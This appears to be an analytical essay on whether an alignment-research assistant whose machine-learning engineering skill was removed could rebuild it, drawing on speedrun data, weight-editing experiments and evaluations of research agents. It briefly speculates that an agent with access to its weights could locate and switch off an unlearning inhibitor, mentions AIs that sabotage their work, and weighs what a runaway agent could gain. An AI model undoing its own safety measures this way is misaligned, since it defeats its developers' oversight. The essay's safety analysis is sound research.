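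To study a model's internals, the assistant must know what each layer computes and how the layers connect. It could therefore learn the design of a modern language model from the models it examines, rather than having to invent a design that took researchers years to find.

### What takes experiments to discover

Much of the rest is knowledge of what works in practice. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of how much there is to know. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 documented improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, a 33-fold speedup. METR estimated that a 1% speedup took a person roughly 16 hours, and contestants said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

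A 33-fold speedup amounts to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At METR's rate, they would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The true figure is probably lower because early improvements tend to be easier. METR also considers its estimate very uncertain.

An assistant that rebuilt the skill from first principles would probably start near the slow end of this range. That would be good enough for small experiments, because a run that should take two minutes would take about an hour if it were 33 times slower. The same inefficiency would be prohibitive in a run that should take three months on thousands of processors.

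The assistant could then improve by experimenting. CMA-ES, a search algorithm that uses no knowledge of machine learning, found settings for Karpathy's training program that worked almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6's changes to the code. Rediscovering facts about small models this way takes little compute, but observing a fact that shows up only in very large runs requires such a run, and few alignment projects need one.

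AI agents that still have the skill make new discoveries slowly. METR started several of them from a speedrun record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. But contestants had already found the easier improvements by then, so this result is a poor guide to how fast an agent could rediscover them.

### What three kinds of alignment work leave available

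| Kind of work | What it needs | What the assistant could rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability experiments | Model designs, linear algebra, recording activations, training probes and sparse autoencoders | Training loops, settings and debugging for small networks |
| Training interventions | Fine-tuning or pretraining models on altered data or rewards, and comparing them with controls | Most of the skill, up to the scale of its own experiments |
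| Conceptual work | Arguments about goals, incentives and oversight, and a general idea of how training shapes behaviour | The principles of training, with little chance to test them |

Of the kinds of alignment research, work on training interventions leaves a model the most to rebuild the skill from. Suppose an assistant is asked to test whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model less deceptive. It must train two models under the same conditions, notice if either run has gone wrong, and decide whether the difference between the models is larger than chance would produce. After fifty such projects, it would have seen many failed runs and learned what usually caused them. A developer could hardly remove the skill without leaving the assistant unable to do this research, which fits the doubt Roland and colleagues expressed about separating skills that overlap heavily.

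Somewhat less of the skill can be rebuilt from what interpretability research needs. Many interpretability experiments only examine a model that has already been trained, and the networks that researchers train for this work are usually small. An assistant limited to it could become competent at engineering small networks and still know little about dividing a training run among thousands of processors.

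A conceptual researcher might ask whether an AI that learned to be honest in short conversations would stay honest during a month-long project. The answer depends on the fact that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, not on the choice of optimiser. The assistant could still derive backpropagation and write a training program, but if it can't run code, it can't find the errors in its first attempt.

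### Whether alignment and capabilities skills can be separated

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny say they think AIs taking over safety research would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and development, and good at messy conceptual questions. They would rather hand the work to less capable models, which are safer, so they suggest developing the abilities that safety research needs faster than more dangerous ones. If they are right that AI research skill is among those abilities, an assistant without it could help with safety research but could not take it over.

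The main objection to their suggestion is that the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. Current models reason poorly about questions that have no checkable answer, and fixing this would help a team building stronger AI as much as one trying to make AI safe. Training can also improve abilities it wasn't aimed at. Training on logic puzzles, for example, has raised scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Removal faces the same difficulty, since it tries to lower one ability without lowering the other.

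Philosophy may be an exception, and the best case for removal starts there. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a measured score improves, normal science by experiments and proofs, and conceptual research mostly by thinking about whether the arguments are right. Carlsmith puts much capabilities research in the first group, much alignment research in the second, and some alignment research in the third. An assistant confined to conceptual research could plausibly do without engineering skill, and it would be of least direct use to someone trying to raise a benchmark score.

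However, much conceptual work is "fuzzy" in the sense Bowkis and colleagues warned about, so people are bad at judging it. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else, including methods for detecting AIs that deliberately sabotage their work. An assistant without engineering skill could contribute little to that first step.

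Carlsmith finds some comfort in the overlap between alignment and capabilities research. Problems with evaluating research also slow the automation of capabilities work, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them.

### How good current models are at the engineering

The most direct way to test rederivation would be to remove machine learning skill from a strong model, give the model a computer and measure how much of the skill it rebuilds. The evidence here comes instead from models that never lost the skill. It shows how strong their general abilities are and how much skill a model could recover, but it can't show how quickly the model would recover it.

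*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models. METR rates each task by how long it takes people, and in its earlier results the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months. The new tests add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. An alignment assistant would keep its coding and mathematical abilities, so it is less likely to rediscover the removed skill as slowly as Roger expected.

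Results inside companies are uneven even within engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at work on code that serves finished models to users. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so these figures partly reflect those choices. Still, they suggest that working with very large systems is hard even for a model with full knowledge of machine learning, and it would probably be harder for a model without that knowledge.

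### Editing weights directly

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collaborators reported a result that looks like a new kind of engineering skill. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% without training it, by changing 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights.

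*Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Astra edited Qwen's weights to reduce repetition. Qwen tended to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of space, which happened in 93% of its answers. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the weights of two layers and corrected it, after which that share fell to 33.1%. The edit added no mathematical knowledge. The researchers found no significant improvement when they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself.

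The result would be evidence for rederivation if Astra had invented the method. Hindustan Times reports that Fazl Barez, first author of *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, said Astra probably had the ability only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. If so, Astra was applying existing research, and a model that had never seen it might not have managed the repair.

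*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) offers some support for Barez's explanation, although it tested a different model and only that model's ability to read weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked what they had learned to recognise. Opus used its knowledge of a common library's default settings to work out, correctly, that one network had stopped after about three training steps. It also identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle pictures. But it gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and its best guess was still CIFAR-10 after Ahmed had scrambled the weights. When Ahmed changed the order of the classifier's outputs, Opus found the new grouping but attached the wrong names because it relied on the usual order. Removing machine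 learning text would erase the remembered datasets and default settings but leave the ability to do the arithmetic.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested more kinds of weight editing and limited how often the models could run the networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 at writing small networks from scratch, including ones that play simple video games, and 0.40 at repairing faulty ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.86 and 0.57, though on fewer repair tasks. No repair of a language model came close to what ordinary training achieved. Writing weights by hand can therefore produce a network without a training loop, but it has worked only for networks far smaller than a modern language model.

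Weight editing may matter more for undoing unlearning. Marasini and colleagues point out that an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an existing skill but can't supply complex knowledge that a model never learned. Qian and colleagues proposed that unlearning adds such an obstacle, an inhibitor that covers a whole subject. An agent with access to the weights might find this inhibitor and switch it off, much as Astra stopped the repetition. This is a guess based on the similarity between the two cases, but it is another reason to prefer filtering to unlearning.

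An agent might also use examples to write a small new skill into the weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI editors received sixteen examples of a task and the exact format of the test. Their edits could match fine-tuning, but they did not carry over to other wordings of the prompt. Debugging a training run requires a much more flexible ability.

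### Engineering without research judgement

Building a working experiment is only part of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separated that part from the rest using what it calls shadow evaluations. An AI agent was given the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

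They used two papers. One, whose authors include two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors and the web.

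The agents did all the engineering, which included renting processors, fixing machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. A single alignment question can involve a lot of engineering. In the personas project, the agent fine-tuned models of several sizes, repeated the result on a second model family, and compared rival ways of steering behaviour.

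The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected its hypotheses after small tests, then concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats to their claims but didn't redesign the experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

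This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and a second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability in frontier AI research.

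Later results with other models and tasks mostly agree. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which counts against a purely conceptual assistant. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had agents choose their own questions and write five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty.

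OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. They said most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The exceptions were in pretraining, where staff developed some solutions together with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with important ideas. Another researcher still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

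### The ceiling on recovery

Restoring a skill can at best return a model to about the level of the version that never lost it. If a developer removed engineering skill from Opus 4.8 and someone fully restored it, the model would be a capable engineer but still could not bring an open-ended research project to a good conclusion on its own. For the models tested so far, this limits what a runaway agent could gain by rebuilding the skill. It could train and repair models, but it might waste much of its computing power on bad projects.

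The limit matters much less when people supply the judgement. In its study of Anthropic, METR attributed around 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress to AI. Yet Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A team that knows which experiments to run can therefore gain a great deal from a model that has recovered only its engineering skill.

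The same evidence weakens the case for a conceptual assistant without engineering skill. Many models can already do the engineering, but few have good judgement about open-ended questions. If a developer trained an assistant to excel at such questions and then removed its engineering skill, another model could easily supply that skill. If the assistant's judgement also applied to capabilities research, the two models together could do what the agents in the shadow evaluations could not.
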